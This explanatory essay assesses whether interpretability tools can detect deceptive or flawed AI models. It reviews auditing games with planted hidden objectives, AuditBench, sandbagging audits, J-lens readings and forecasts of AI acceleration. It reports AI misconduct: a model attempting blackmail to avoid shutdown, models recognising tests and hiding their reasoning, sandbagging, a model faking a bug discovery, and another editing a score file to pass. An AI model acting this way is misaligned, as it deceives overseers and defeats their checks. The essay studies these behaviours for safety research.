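Even an accurate scan can lose its value if a developer trains the model to pass it. Amodei's condition that interpretability should serve as a hidden test comes from machine-learning practice. Researchers usually divide their examples into a training set, from which the model learns, and a test set, which they hold back to measure what it has learned. If test examples get into the training set, a high score means little. In a footnote to the 2025 essay, Amodei likens the methods that shape a model's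 behaviour to the training set and interpretability to the test set. If developers keep scans out of training, a clean result is independent evidence, because the model was never rewarded for producing it.

Training a model to lower a probe's score destroys that independence. Such training may hide deception from the probe instead of removing it, so the probe can end up giving an honest model and a deceptive one the same low score. If the scan then passes every model, a 10 per cent prior probability of deception is still 10 per cent after a clean result. The developer might still quote the 90 per cent sensitivity it measured before the training.

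Amodei adds that developers should not use the scan too many times to adjust training within one production run, because each use leaks a little information about the test. He thinks the information leaks much more slowly than it would if developers trained directly on the scan's results, but it could still accumulate. Suppose a developer retrains a flawed model after every alarm until a version passes, but the retraining never removes the flaw. If the scan has an independent 90 per cent chance of catching the flaw in each version, a flawed version will pass within ten attempts about 65 per cent of the time.

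The footnote therefore limits the essay's comparison with medical imaging. Repeatedly retraining a model to fix what a scan finds can favour flaws that the scan misses, whereas treating a tumour does not make it harder to see. A developer could reduce this problem by using one set of tools to guide repairs and reserving another for the final check. The two sets would have to differ enough that the second would catch flaws that the first missed.

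A model can recognise a test even if the test was kept out of its training. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) reports that in safety tests, OpenAI's model Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested. Astra also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. Developers therefore have reason to scan models during ordinary work as well as during tests.

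### What an announcement should contain

If Anthropic announces that it has met the goal, outsiders will need enough information to check the claim. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models described the existing level of risk and did not claim to have achieved a level set in advance. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) also quotes Amodei acknowledging that the company still chooses what its reports "include and omit". Outside evaluators could help, and Amodei says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with access similar to that of employees.

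A convincing announcement would contain:

- a list of the kinds of problem covered, fixed before testing, with separate results for deception and other severe problems;
- the sensitivity and false-positive rate for each kind, with the number of independent cases and the margin of error;
- an account of who planted the flaws and how, and of any natural flaws that the tools found or missed;
- a comparison with behavioural tests alone, showing what interpretability added;
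- a statement of whether any training used the tools' signals, and how often the developer consulted them before the final scan;
- the names of the models scanned, including the most capable ones in internal use, and whether each scan finished before the company began using or selling the model;
- confirmation from outside evaluators that they chose the test cases, saw all the results and were free to publish the misses.

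## What interpretability has detected in tests

Auditing games come closest to testing whether interpretability can reliably detect flaws, because the researchers plant the flaw and so know the right answer. In the best-known game, in 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective. Developers often train models using reward models, which score responses and so shape what a model learns to produce. Marks and colleagues trained their model on documents about biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate or for advice to drink bottled water. The model learned to cater to these biases, and further training taught it to conceal this.

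*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) notes that three of the four teams that investigated the model discovered the objective. This result measures sensitivity for only one planted flaw, and four teams are a small sample. If each team had a 25 per cent chance of success, three or more would still succeed about 5 per cent of the time. The game included no sound models, so it could not measure false positives.

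Anthropic later replaced the human teams with AI agents, which can play the same game many times without remembering the answer. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) describes agents that could chat with the model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. In one run, the interpretability tools led an agent to suspect that the model recommended bottled water too often. The agent asked for travel advice about Switzerland, and the model suggested packing bottled water.

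A single agent discovered the full objective in 13 per cent of attempts. Agents tended to fixate on their early guesses. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent. Both figures may overstate the agents' ability, because Anthropic used this game to develop them as well as to test them.

Anthropic found that the interpretability tools and the search of the training data were both key to winning, so it is unclear how much interpretability would achieve alone. The data search may also have been unusually effective because the flaw came from documents that described it, so searching for the right words could lead straight to the cause. A flaw that emerges gradually from ordinary training may have no such documents, in which case finding it would depend more on interpretability.

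### Audits of many planted flaws

A game with one flaw can't show how a tool performs on different kinds of problem, so Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 flawed models for *AuditBench*, all versions of the openly available Llama 3.3 70B. They chose 14 behaviours, including constant flattery, invented citations on AI safety and a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour into some models with conversations that demonstrated it and into others with documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

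An AI agent investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. At the end of each run it made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. The experiment therefore gives a generous estimate of sensitivity to planted flaws. It does not measure false positives, because all 56 models had a planted flaw and a run could still succeed with nine wrong guesses.

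Agents that could only chat with a model succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs. The three best tools did not look inside the model at all. They used a second model to write many varied prompts, such as passages for the target to continue, and they raised the success rate to between 51.6 and 58.0 per cent. The five white-box tools, which read or alter a model's internal activations, did worse. Their average effect depended on how the researchers had trained the flawed models:

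| How the behaviour was planted | Training against confession | Average change in success rate with white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | Up 6.7 points |
| Conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | Down 3.5 points |
| Conversations | Stronger | Down 3.8 points |

The tools therefore helped most on the models that were easiest to audit. This is a bad pattern for a safeguard against deception, because behavioural tests most need support when a model hides its aims well. On the hardest group, which combined conversations with stronger training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2 per cent.

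Interpretability tools helped more in some cases than the averages suggest. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a user discussed specific legislation. On one version of this model, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 when it also had a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder revealed features related to AI governance and criticism of government, which gave the agent topics to ask about. But two of the prompting tools, which need no access to the model's internals, raised the figure to 15 of 16.

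Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated at programming tasks by writing the test answers into its code. The autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agents responded with general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. The agents ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues say that the gap between what a tool reveals and what an agent finds may narrow as agents improve.

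On the other hand, the behaviours may have been unusually easy to find, because the researchers planted each one with a short, narrow course of training. The study is still the best available measure of sensitivity across many flaws, and its results support only a modest role for interpretability.

### Tests that include sound models

Other experiments have included models with nothing planted in them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested the audit that Anthropic performs before it releases a model. They trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two benign ones. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations per model. A human auditor then had two hours to read the results and decide which models were saboteurs.

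The auditor classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of a model trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each benign model. He was essential because the agent's own summaries and scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Individual conversations contained evidence against the other two, but the agent lost it by averaging over thousands of them.

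This experiment measures both sensitivity and false positives, but on very few cases. The audit raised no false alarms on the two benign models, but with so few, the false-positive rate could still be as high as 78 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence). The saboteurs also made no effort to hide. The result is encouraging for pre-release testing, but it isn't evidence for interpretability because the audit was behavioural.

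The harder case is sandbagging, in which a model performs badly on purpose. This worries developers because a model could use it to hide dangerous abilities. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) had one team build models that underperformed unless a user supplied a password. The password had to raise performance by at least 10 percentage points on at least one task, to show that the model still had the ability it was hiding. The team could also build benign models designed to provoke false alarms.

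Sheshadri and colleagues report that the auditors could not identify the sandbagging models from behaviour alone. This supports the argument that developers need evidence beyond a model's answers. However, the failure of behavioural tests does not show that looking inside the model would have succeeded, and a password is only a simple stand-in for a model's own choice of when to underperform.

### Sparse autoencoders against simpler probes

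For several years, much of the hope for such internal evidence rested on sparse autoencoders. If they could break a model's activations into the concepts the model really uses, a developer might notice a dangerous concept without knowing in advance to look for it. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether autoencoders were useful for the practical task of recognising users' harmful requests.

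They used Gemma 2 9B, one of the company's smaller open models, and trained detectors on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts included jailbreaks, and some harmless ones contained alarming text that the user only wanted counted or ignored. The team then tested the detectors on 3,850 prompts from other collections, which included unfamiliar jailbreaks and unfamiliar ways of making harmless prompts look alarming. They expected autoencoders to do well on this test because a detector built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in its training examples.

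A linear probe, which uses a single direction in the model's activations, outperformed the more complex detectors built from autoencoder features. It scored 1.0 on familiar prompts and above 0.999 on the new ones. The score is the chance that the probe rates a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Detectors based on one autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. Detectors that combined about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, and training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

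Part of the problem was that the autoencoders lost information. A linear probe trained on an autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also did worse on new prompts than one trained on the original activations. The autoencoders did help expose a fault in the data. Only the harmless set of prompts contained questions, so one of the best features for separating the two sets was one that responded to question marks. The team corrected the data before the final comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too.

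The score combines sensitivity and false positives, but it measures how well the tools classify users' prompts. The test involved no flaw in a model, planted or natural, so the result does not show that probes can detect deception. Autoencoders failed to beat the simpler probes on a task that the autoencoders' developers thought would suit them, and DeepMind's team gave autoencoders a lower priority as a result.

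In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni and colleagues reached a similar conclusion over many more datasets. They found that autoencoders sometimes outperformed simpler methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of those methods brought no consistent improvement. Simpler methods also matched the autoencoders' apparent strengths, such as finding poor-quality data. In a LessWrong post about the work, they write that promising results repeatedly disappeared once they found a strong method for comparison. They had wanted the autoencoders to succeed, which makes the finding more credible.

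These studies leave open whether autoencoders are useful for exploration, when nobody knows what to look for. *AuditBench* came closer to testing this in 2026 and again found little benefit on average, despite the success with AI regulation.

The strong results for linear probes suggest a more modest plan of training a probe to detect deception itself. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue that nobody can yet measure how well such a probe works, because the field lacks examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. A harmful request is fairly easy to recognise from its text, but identifying strategic deception requires knowing what the model was trying to do, which is what the detector is supposed to establish. The three researchers considered several workarounds and judged them valuable but insufficient.

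### Reading unspoken concepts in frontier models

The best evidence from frontier models comes from the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026). It turns the activations at a chosen point into a ranked list of words. Gurnee and colleagues used it to look for concepts that a model is ready to put into words but has not yet expressed.

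A language model processes text through a series of layers, and only the last layer's activations translate directly into words. The researchers measured how a small change in an earlier layer's activations affects the last layer, both immediately and at later points in the text. They averaged this effect over a thousand passages to obtain a matrix *J*. For an activation *h*, the lens then gives

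word scores = softmax(*W* · norm(*J* *h*)),

where *W* is the model's own conversion from last-layer activations to words, "norm" rescales the values and "softmax" turns them into proportions. The averaging matters because it separates what the model is generally disposed to say from what it happens to say in one passage. Unlike a probe, the lens does not require anyone to choose a concept in advance.

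The researchers applied the lens to a well-known test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an email assistant, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. While the model read the emails, the lens showed words such as "leverage", "threat" and "survival". It also showed "fake" and "fictional", which suggested that the model had recognised the situation as a test.

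To test whether this recognition affected the model's behaviour, the researchers removed the directions for 28 such words from its activations. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. The model remarked that it was in a test in 3 per cent of runs, down from 71 per cent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs (about 7 per cent), up from none. Zero attempts in 180 independent runs would normally suggest a true rate below 2 per cent. The intervention therefore revealed a tendency that nobody had deliberately planted and that the behavioural test had missed.

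This is the most impressive result on frontier models, but it is a single demonstration and does not measure sensitivity or false positives. The altered model still refused to blackmail anyone in 93 per cent of runs, often on ethical grounds. The 7 per cent blackmail rate does not estimate what the unaltered model would do outside a test, because removing these directions may change more than whether the model treats the situation as a test.

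Anthropic has also used the method on cases from its audits of new models. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5 discussed a conversation in which an auditing agent gave the model invented search results saying that Anthropic had disbanded its interpretability team. The model ignored them and told the user about interpretability progress it had made up. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud" while the model was reading the results, so the model had apparently recognised the trick without mentioning it.

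In the audit of Opus 4.6 before its release, the model failed to find a bug in some software and decided to plant one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" appeared in the lens as the model switched to this plan, and "fake" appeared there before the model wrote any related word. In another case, the model had to improve a system's performance score but edited the file containing the score instead. "Manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model typed the false values.

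These cases are valuable because the flaws arose by themselves. But they don't establish how often the lens detects such flaws, since Gurnee and colleagues chose them as illustrations and nobody knows how many similar cases it would miss. In the two Opus 4.6 cases, a careful reader of the full record could also have seen what the model did. The lens mainly added evidence that the model knew its work was fake, which helps distinguish deception from a mistake but doesn't amount to finding a problem that behavioural tests had overlooked.

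The method's results on planted flaws are more systematic. The researchers returned to the model that Marks and colleagues had trained to please biased reward models, and examined the lens output at the point where the model began to respond to various prompts. "Reward" and "bias" appeared among the top 25 words even when the prompt was a simple multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted objective, or in the flawed model when the researchers used an older technique, the logit lens.

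They ran a second experiment on a model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks and become more broadly misaligned. On 40 ordinary coding prompts, words such as "trick" and "secretly" appeared prominently in the lens output when the researchers made the response begin with "I". These words were almost absent for a version of the model without the flaw. On prompts unrelated to coding, however, the lens showed no sign of the flaw, so an auditor who scanned the model only during general conversation would have passed it.

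Both experiments provide some evidence about sensitivity and false positives, but each used only one planted flaw and one comparison model. The researchers also counted "reward" and "bias" because they already knew the hidden objective. An auditor would have seen those words in a list with "chat", "assistant" and "bot", and would have had to realise that they mattered. An auditing game with teams that did not know the hidden objective would be a fairer test.

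Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge other limits. The lens can identify only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two entries. It lists concepts without showing how they are related, and some of its lists make no sense to a human reader. Most importantly for safety, a model can perform well-practised tasks without using the representations that the lens reads, so the lens might not detect deception that had become automatic.

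In the same study, researchers trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to state ethical principles when someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour also improved in uninterrupted conversations, and its dishonesty score on one test fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more prominent in the lens. When the researchers removed the directions for such words, the score rose to 0.22, so the new concepts had contributed to the improvement. For a developer that trains a model this way, finding those words in a later scan is less reassuring, because the training probably put them there.

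### Nanda's case against high reliability

Much of this evidence fits Neel Nanda's May 2025 argument that, without major breakthroughs, neither interpretability nor any other current approach would provide highly reliable safeguards against superintelligent systems. His first reason is that the tools miss features and researchers can misread the ones they find. No one has an independent record of what a model is computing, so researchers must judge their explanations by indirect measures.

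Models seem to contain many special-case rules and half-learned habits alongside their cleaner structure. Nanda guessed that deception would belong to the cleaner structure but was not sure. He added that most of the best results came from small or outdated models, and that a capable AI might learn to compute in ways that particular tools could not read.

Nanda was more hopeful about using interpretability to demonstrate misalignment than to rule it out. Researchers who find a mechanism for deception can test it by changing it and observing the result. If they find none, they have to show that they missed nothing, and it is unclear whether understanding 90 or 99.99 per cent of a model would be enough. The blackmail experiment is an example of demonstrating misalignment. The cheating model shows why ruling it out is difficult, because its flaw was invisible on prompts unrelated to coding.

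He still thought the research worth funding as one of several layers of defence. A probe that uses little compute could monitor every conversation and pass suspicious ones to a slower, more accurate check. Interpretability could also improve behavioural tests, and he suggested changing a model's internal representation of whether it was being tested, much as Gurnee and colleagues later did.

An imperfect test is useful if it catches flaws that other tests miss. Suppose behavioural tests miss 30 per cent of flaws and interpretability misses 50 per cent. If the misses are independent, only 15 per cent of flaws escape both. If interpretability misses every flaw that the behavioural tests miss, 30 per cent still escape and interpretability adds nothing. *AuditBench* gives some reason to worry that the misses overlap, because white-box tools helped least on the models most strongly trained not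 to confess.

The best of several reader replies to Nanda's essay starts from the point that if a safe model and a dangerous one give the same answers in every test a developer can run, no analysis of those answers can tell them apart. Developers then need some evidence from inside the model, even if it is imperfect. One commenter added that developers may not need to find every deceptive mechanism and might only need to know whether deception as a whole is common and rising or rare and falling, which is a much easier question.

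Another commenter argued that experiments with planted flaws may understate the value of interpretability. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly and honest, while researchers put far less effort into how a test model sounds. A real product's answers may therefore reveal less than a test model's, which would give internal evidence a larger advantage in practice. The J-lens results give this argument some support, because a hidden objective left traces even when the model was answering a question about multiplication.

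The reply shows that interpretability may be indispensable, but not that it is reliable. A model that rarely deceives could still deceive its developers on the one occasion that matters. When a commenter cited deception probes with a reported accuracy of 95 to 99 per cent, Nanda answered that he would be shocked if probes could exceed 99 per cent on unfamiliar situations in new generations of models. No published test contradicts him, but he said he was not very confident about the limits of future research.

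### How far this is from detecting most problems

Nanda's argument does not rule out Anthropic's goal for 2027, because his standard for high reliability is far stricter than detecting "most" problems. The goal has to be judged against the measurements.

In *AuditBench*, the broadest measurement of sensitivity, agents with white-box tools averaged below 50 per cent, even with ten guesses and on the easiest group of models. According to Anthropic's summary, these tools help mainly on easier targets. The study appeared five months before the J-lens, which may well do better. Researchers can test the J-lens on the same 56 models, which are public.

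The larger gap in the evidence is about false positives. Apart from the sandbagging game, where the behavioural test failed, the experiments with sound models either included only one or two of them or did not rely on interpretability. For flaws that arise on their own, there are striking individual cases but no detection rate.

Interpretability can now help find some serious flaws, explain others and expose weaknesses in behavioural tests. In 2026, researchers used it to do all three on commercial models. But by that autumn, the published evidence was still far from showing that it could reliably detect most problems. Another year of progress like that between the logit lens and the J-lens could make it much more sensitive, but developers would still need large, blind tests on varied flaws and sound models before treating a clean scan as a reason to proceed.

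## Which comes first, understanding or dangerous capability

A developer that cannot yet detect most flaws in its models might defend scaling by saying that it will be able to before the models become dangerous. The dates Amodei gave in 2025 offer little support for this. He bet that a mature scan would arrive between April 2030 and April 2035, and feared that very powerful AI would arrive in 2026 or 2027. If he was right about both, the danger would arrive at least two years before the scan, and perhaps nine.

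However, the dates for the scan are a range he would bet on, while 2026 or 2027 is the earliest he thought powerful AI might appear. A person could accept both predictions and still give understanding a fair chance of coming first.

In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic has since called it plausible that "as soon as early 2027" its systems could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security, such as weapons development and AI itself. The company expects to have systematic alignment audits and close monitoring of its own AI development by then, but it does not list a mature scan. Early 2027 is about three years before the period in which Amodei expected one.

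Forecasts of understanding are harder to find than forecasts of capability, and some of them share a source. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a memo published by the Federation of American Scientists, compares a forecast that understanding will take 5 to 10 years with a forecast of human-level AI by 2027. It warns that policymakers may have to choose between deploying powerful systems that nobody understands and falling behind. But the memo takes its figure for understanding from Amodei, so it adds no independent evidence about how long understanding will take. Nanda is less hopeful and doesn't expect interpretability to become highly reliable without major breakthroughs.

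### When a model counts as dangerous

The comparison also depends on what counts as dangerous. One threshold in Anthropic's safety policy concerns AI-assisted research that doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Zinner (2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met, in an amendment to the prospectus for its planned share sale. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In the system card for its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, Anthropic says that it does not consider that model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

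The threshold is an early warning, and a company can reach it without having built a model that could cause a catastrophe. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates models from several developers, reviewed Anthropic's risk report of August 2026. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

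If they are right, Anthropic took nearly four months to declare that it had reached its own threshold. That is a problem for the conditional version of the argument, in which developers scale only while understanding keeps up, because developers would have to notice when a model had become dangerous as well as judge how well they understood it.

### How fast capability is advancing

METR published a longer study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its review. Researchers spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and interviewed about 15 staff members. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true multiple were 1.3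 or 3.

The main public evidence of acceleration is an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, quotes passages that put the index's growth since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had therefore made about two years of progress, at the old pace, in one year. METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

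If a dangerous capability was four years away at the old pace, it would take about 3.1 years at 1.3 times that pace, 2 years at twice the pace, and 1.3 years at three times the pace. Doubling the pace, which is in the middle of METR's range, would therefore shorten the wait by two years, as much as the lead Amodei hoped export controls would provide.

The estimate is fragile, though. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports two of METR's own doubts. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more exceptional than it is. METR's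 researchers also disagreed with one another about some of the findings, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

Outsiders cannot settle these doubts because METR had to let Anthropic redact its report, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He agreed that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but said it was "hard to say exactly how much".

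Staff estimates of the speed-up are much higher and much less reliable. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount. If AI sped up 55 per cent of a project twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the whole project would go only about twice as fast (1 ÷ (0.45 + 0.55 ÷ 12) ≈ 2).

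Anthropic's count of code has a similar weakness. *When AI builds itself* reports that each of the company's engineers produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity. A better sign of change is the share of model research that Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise. Anthropic put this share at 26 per cent in August 2026, up from none in February, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

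### Forecasts that disagree

METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computation that would stop further progress within 12 months, but it was not confident of this. Some commentators have extrapolated further, to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts this less than a year away, and quotes Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's figures to nearly full automation of its research by the end of 2027.

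Todd had been more doubtful earlier in the year, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* He considered whether the strong results of Claude Mythos were a fluke, and noted that progress looked exactly on trend, or slightly below it, when he counted only tasks that models could complete 80 per cent of the time. This matters because an AI system that runs a research programme has to be dependable over long stretches of work.

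Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a different claim very unlikely, namely that AI help was worth as much to Anthropic as having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast. METR's later finding is compatible with that doubt because the finding concerns the pace of progress, which also depends on how much computation is available for experiments.

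Progress could also slow. The post *METR Time Horizons* discusses the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long a person would need to do them. Its author expected a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts, took up a sizeable share of spending on computation. The author still thought the pace at the time of writing suggested a median of three years to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people on most tasks. That would be around 2029, before April 2030.

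None of these forecasts shows that dangerous capability will come first, and most extrapolate from less than two years of unusual progress. Still, Amodei no longer writes as if safety work will keep up without a slowdown. In September 2026, he called for developers to improve capabilities more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up".

### What the dates imply

A simple calculation illustrates how much depends on these forecasts. Its dates are assumptions, not predictions. Suppose a mature scan is equally likely to arrive at any time between April 2030 and April 2035, and dangerous capability at any time between 1 January 2027 and 1 January 2037. Suppose also that neither date affects the other.

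The average date for the scan is then October 2032, which is 4.25 years before the end of the ten-year period in which dangerous capability could arrive. The chance that understanding comes first is 4.25 ÷ 10, or about 42 per cent. If someone delays dangerous capability by two years and interpretability research continues as before, 6.25 of the ten years fall after the average scan date, and the chance rises to about 62 per cent.

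If danger instead arrives between 1 January 2026 and 1 January 2028, the period that Amodei feared, understanding has no chance of coming first. A two-year delay would move the end of that period to 1 January 2030, three months before the earliest date for the scan, so the chance would still be zero. An even chance would require a delay of five years and nine months. The same delay can therefore be very valuable or worthless, depending on when danger would otherwise arrive, which nobody knows.

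The example favours interpretability because it assumes the scan will eventually arrive. If there is a one-in-three chance that it never does, the 42 per cent falls to 28 per cent.

It also treats the two dates as independent, although faster AI research could bring both forward. In the next table, the ten-year period for danger stays the same, but one or both kinds of research go twice as fast from 1 January 2027, halving the remaining time.

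| What goes twice as fast | Chance that understanding comes first | With danger delayed by two years |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 42% | 62% |
| Capability only | 6% | 28% |
| Interpretability only | 71% | 91% |
| Both | 42% | 82% |

Speeding up interpretability and capability research equally does not change the odds that understanding comes first, because it shortens both waits by the same proportion. It does make a delay more valuable. If both double in speed, a two-year delay allows four years' worth of interpretability research at the old pace. If only capability research speeds up, understanding almost always comes too late. METR's assessment is evidence that capability research has accelerated, so the timing premise now depends heavily on whether interpretability research is accelerating too.

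### Whether AI speeds up interpretability as much

There are good reasons to expect AI to speed up interpretability research somewhat. Interpretability researchers, like other AI researchers, write code and run experiments, and models can help with both. Researchers have used AI for years to label the features they find, which Amodei calls autointerpretability. Anthropic has also built agents that audit models.

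Automation has already sped up work in another area of safety. Anthropic reported in October 2026 that its automated search for jailbreaks took 24 to 48 hours to do work that had taken the human participants weeks or months. If interpretability sped up anywhere near as much, the scan might arrive well before 2030.

Jailbreaking suits automation because an attempt either gets past the filter or does not. AI has sped up capability research most visibly on tasks with similarly clear answers. Interpretability lacks such answers where safety most needs them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda argued in 2025 that the field has few examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest. An AI system could produce thousands of plausible explanations of a model's features, but people would still have to work out which were true. If this checking takes up half of a project and AI makes the other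 half ten times as fast, the whole project goes only 1.8 times as fast.

Researchers can remove part of this obstacle by turning interpretability into problems with known answers. The 56 flawed models in *AuditBench* are a start, because an AI system could develop new tools and immediately check whether they find more of the planted flaws. But the system might learn to exploit traces left by the planting, which would raise its score without making the tools better at finding natural flaws. Researchers would need new test models, made by different methods, to detect this.

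A model doing automated safety research may also have the flaw it is looking for. A model with a hidden aim would have a reason to do this work badly, and in the sandbagging game human auditors could not identify underperforming models from behaviour alone. Developers could use an older, better-understood model instead, but it would be a weaker researcher. They could also let a new model propose methods and then test those methods on flaws it had never seen. Both precautions take time, and capability researchers don't need them because they can usually tell from a benchmark whether an idea has worked.

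The future systems that Nanda hopes will make breakthroughs in interpretability may also be dangerous. The better a system is at this research, the more likely it is to be good at AI research in general, and Anthropic treats that ability as a warning sign under its own threshold.

A developer can deliberately favour safety research. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier. During the wait, nobody at the company may use the model for research to make the next generation more capable. Safety and security researchers may use it if Anthropic has judged it safe for internal work.

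The Indian Express lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. At that rate, a two-week head start covers a sizeable part of the time each model is the company's best. But capability researchers can keep using the previous model, which may be only a month or two older, so the advantage is smaller than it looks. It is unlikely to offset a lasting difference in how well the two kinds of research suit automation.

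METR set out to measure capability growth, AI's contribution and the likely bottlenecks, so its figures do not show whether interpretability is keeping pace. A developer could produce much of the missing evidence by testing each new generation of its interpretability tools on the same hidden set of flawed and sound models. It could then publish the changes in sensitivity and false positives alongside the change in capability. Without such a comparison, the claim that AI will speed up understanding more than dangerous capability remains untested.

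### How much partial understanding helps

Partial understanding already helps, as Amodei argues, so the comparison should also include the 2027 goal. Suppose Anthropic can reliably detect most problems by 1 January 2028, and this is enough to prevent a catastrophe. In the example with danger spread over ten years, the chance that understanding comes first is then 90 per cent. In the example with danger before 2028, a two-year delay raises that chance from zero to 100 per cent. These figures are much better because the standard is lower, and they depend on the lower standard being enough.

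Partial understanding may also go out of date. A tool that works on one generation of models can fail on the next, especially if the new models are better at recognising tests or represent familiar concepts differently. Developers who scale quickly therefore have to spend part of their effort re-establishing for new models what they knew about earlier ones.

A larger difficulty with using partial understanding as a reason to scale is that a developer can understand its models better and still run more risk. Suppose a developer's current model has a 10 per cent chance of a serious flaw, and the developer acquires the scan from the earlier example with 50 per cent sensitivity. A clean result lowers the chance to about 5.5 per cent. If the developer instead treats the scan as permission to train a more capable model with a 20 per cent chance of a flaw, a clean result leaves a chance of about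 11.6 per cent, which is higher than the 10 per cent it faced without the scan. A flaw in the more capable model could also do more damage.

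## Whether understanding frontier models requires building them

Some safety researchers argue more directly for training a more capable model, saying they need one to study. If they are right, scaling is part of the safety work, and a developer that stopped scaling to wait for safety research would also slow that research down.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Anthropic made this argument in 2023. It expected the worst problems to appear only near human level, and it said that some safety methods work only with large models, such as debate, in which models argue opposing sides of a question for a person to judge. It also said that researchers would have to learn how safety methods change as models grow. If large models turned out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only large models could provide compelling evidence of this.

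*The Checklist* (2024), an essay by Sam Bowman, who leads a technical safety research group at Anthropic, called staying close to the frontier "perhaps our top priority" in the period before AI can do every job that a person can do remotely, including AI research. He made this subject to safety constraints that might be very demanding. He argued that a company that ran short of computing power, botched a major training run or missed a change in methods would lose most of its opportunity to contribute. Bowman presented this as his own view, not a company commitment, and he also wanted Anthropic to be ready to pause. His priorities can conflict, since a training run and a large safety experiment may need the same computers.

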